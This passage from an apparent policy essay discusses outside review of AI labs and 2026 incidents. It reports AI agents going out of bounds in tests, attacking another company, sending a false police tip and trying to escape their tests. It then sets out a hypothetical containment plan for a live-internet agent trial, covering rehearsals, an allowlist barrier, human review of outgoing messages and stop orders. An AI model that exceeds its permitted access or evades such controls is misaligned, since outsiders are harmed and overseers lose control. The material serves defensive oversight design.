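Outside reviewers also face pressures. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR also acknowledges considering whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again, and that this affected some decisions about the text. This pressure will remain as long as companies can choose whether to invite anyone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst,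 or at least review the company's investigation.

### How much time do slow institutions give?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will determine how fast it changes society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to reform rather than simply resist. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to get better at withstanding harm instead of relying only on well-behaved models.

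If they are right, a funder will often have years between a working prototype and its widespread use to consult the public and change course. The 2026 incidents also support their point about withstanding harm. A spam filter stopped the false tip and a careful person rejected the harmful code, though neither was connected to the agents' developers.

An autonomous AI agent can hurt someone before society has adopted it. OpenAI's agents went from their first shared messages to an attack on another company in about three days. During a test, slow institutions are more of a danger than a protection, because the people who could stop the agent may not find out until it has finished.

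### An illustration: testing an agent on the live internet

In a hypothetical project, a public funder pays a university team to build an agent that looks for wrong opening hours on public libraries' websites and drafts a correction for each one. The team now wants to try it on real sites.

The team limits the test to 20 runs, with one agent at a time. Each run lasts two hours and allows at most 500 actions, for a maximum of 10,000 actions in total. Some libraries will have no mistakes on their sites, so the agent must be able to report that it found nothing and still get full marks. Both OpenAI and AISI had given agents tasks that were impossible, or seemed to be, and this probably encouraged some of the bad behavior.

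The team first rehearses on offline copies of the websites. If the agent goes out of bounds in one run out of 79, as the models other than Mythos 5 did at AISI, there is a 78 percent chance that it would stay in bounds in all 20 of 20 rehearsals. With 200 rehearsals, that chance falls to 8 percent. Rehearsals require little more than computer time, so the team does 200.

ARIA requires the effects of outdoor experiments to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, which is a useful test for the agent's actions too. Opening a web page would normally pass, but sending a message to a librarian would not, because the librarian might act on it before anyone could withdraw it. The agent may therefore write corrections but not send them, and a member of the team reads each one and decides whether to send it.

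Telling an agent to use only approved sites isn't enough to enforce that limit. AISI (2026) concluded after its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Separate software between the agent and the internet therefore allows it to open only pages on the approved sites.

The team writes to 200 libraries, explains the test and uses only the sites of those that agree. This is slower than picking sites at random, but it gives the team a list of those the experiment could affect, as the ice experiments had. Each library gets a telephone number, and the team promises to report any unintended action within 24 hours. By comparison, Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip after finding it.

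A government evaluator from outside the team spends a week trying to get past the barrier, using an agent at least as capable as the team's. The evaluator can refuse permission for the live test, and the funder publishes the evaluator's reasons. Approval covers one named model with one set of tools. If the team wants to use a newer model, it has to repeat the rehearsals and ask for approval again.

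If the agent tries to reach any other site or submit anything, the software blocks the attempt, ends the run and alerts a person on duty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar system that the company now uses to catch models trying to escape their tests. All the runs stop until the evaluator has read the logs if a second attempt is blocked or if anything gets through to an outsider.

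Speed matters because the agent can take 250 actions an hour. At that pace, it could take 18,000 actions if nobody noticed a problem for three days, as happened at AISI. The evaluator sends a stop order at a time the team doesn't know in advance, and the agent has to halt within ten seconds.

These limits make the test less realistic. The team won't learn how the agent behaves on a site whose owner never agreed to the test, or what it would do if it could send messages by itself. If all 20 runs go well, the team could ask for permission to let the agent send its own corrections to ten of the libraries. The funder should treat that request as a new experiment, because the messages would be irreversible.
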